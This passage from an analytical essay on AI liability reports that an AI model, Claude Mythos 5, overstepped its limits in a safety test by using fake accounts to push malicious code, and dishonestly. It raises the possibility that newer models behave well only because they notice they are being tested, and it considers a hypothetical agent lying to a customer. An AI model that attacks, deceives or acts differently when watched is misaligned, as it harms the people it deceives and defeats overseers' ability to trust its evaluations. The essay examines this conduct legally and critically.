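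Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models realise they are being tested. In 2 per cent of samples, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits). The newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has a different aim from one that always behaves well, but the two would get the same results in these scenarios.

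### Whether the machine takes the blame

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". People would describe a bad employee in much the same way, and some critics object that such language shifts blame from the people who made and used the system. Those people's choices mattered in July. AISI said its own evaluation design had enabled the incident "to some degree", according to The Record. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also said it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to deceive people.

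These facts matter most on Ayres and Balkin's approach. AISI could argue that a reasonable tester wouldn't have foreseen the attack, since it said the severity was beyond anything it had anticipated. That argument would be much harder to make for a tester who used the same set-up today.

The objection also has a legal version. When one person's carelessness gives another the opportunity to do harm, the second person's deliberate act can relieve the first of liability. If courts treated an AI agent as the second person, its developer could argue that the agent's decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Critics of List's argument for machine free will had a similar worry.

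Gervais and Nay reply that attributing intent to a system's conduct is a separate step from deciding who is liable for it. If a salesperson lies to a customer, a court can find that the salesperson lied and, partly on that basis, order the employer to pay. A finding that Maria's agent lied would work the same way, except that the agent has no money and can't share the liability. Gervais and Nay cite Anderson v. TikTok, in which a US appeals court treated a recommendation algorithm's choices as the platform's own conduct. They add that if courts ignored the apparent purpose in what AI systems do, developers, deployers and users could each use the system's autonomy as an excuse.

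This reply works for liability, as long as courts refuse to treat the agent as an independent person whose decision relieves everyone else of responsibility. Gervais and Nay say that courts are becoming less inclined to do that. The reply is weaker for blame in the ordinary sense, because someone who reads that a model lied may never ask who trained it or gave it access to the internet.

The reply also requires that a court can attribute the agent's conduct to someone. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom courts could find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that role. If Maria's agent kept selling vans after her business had closed and she had disappeared, Tom could prove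 that it had lied to him but could sue only the developer, or perhaps the company whose computers it ran on.
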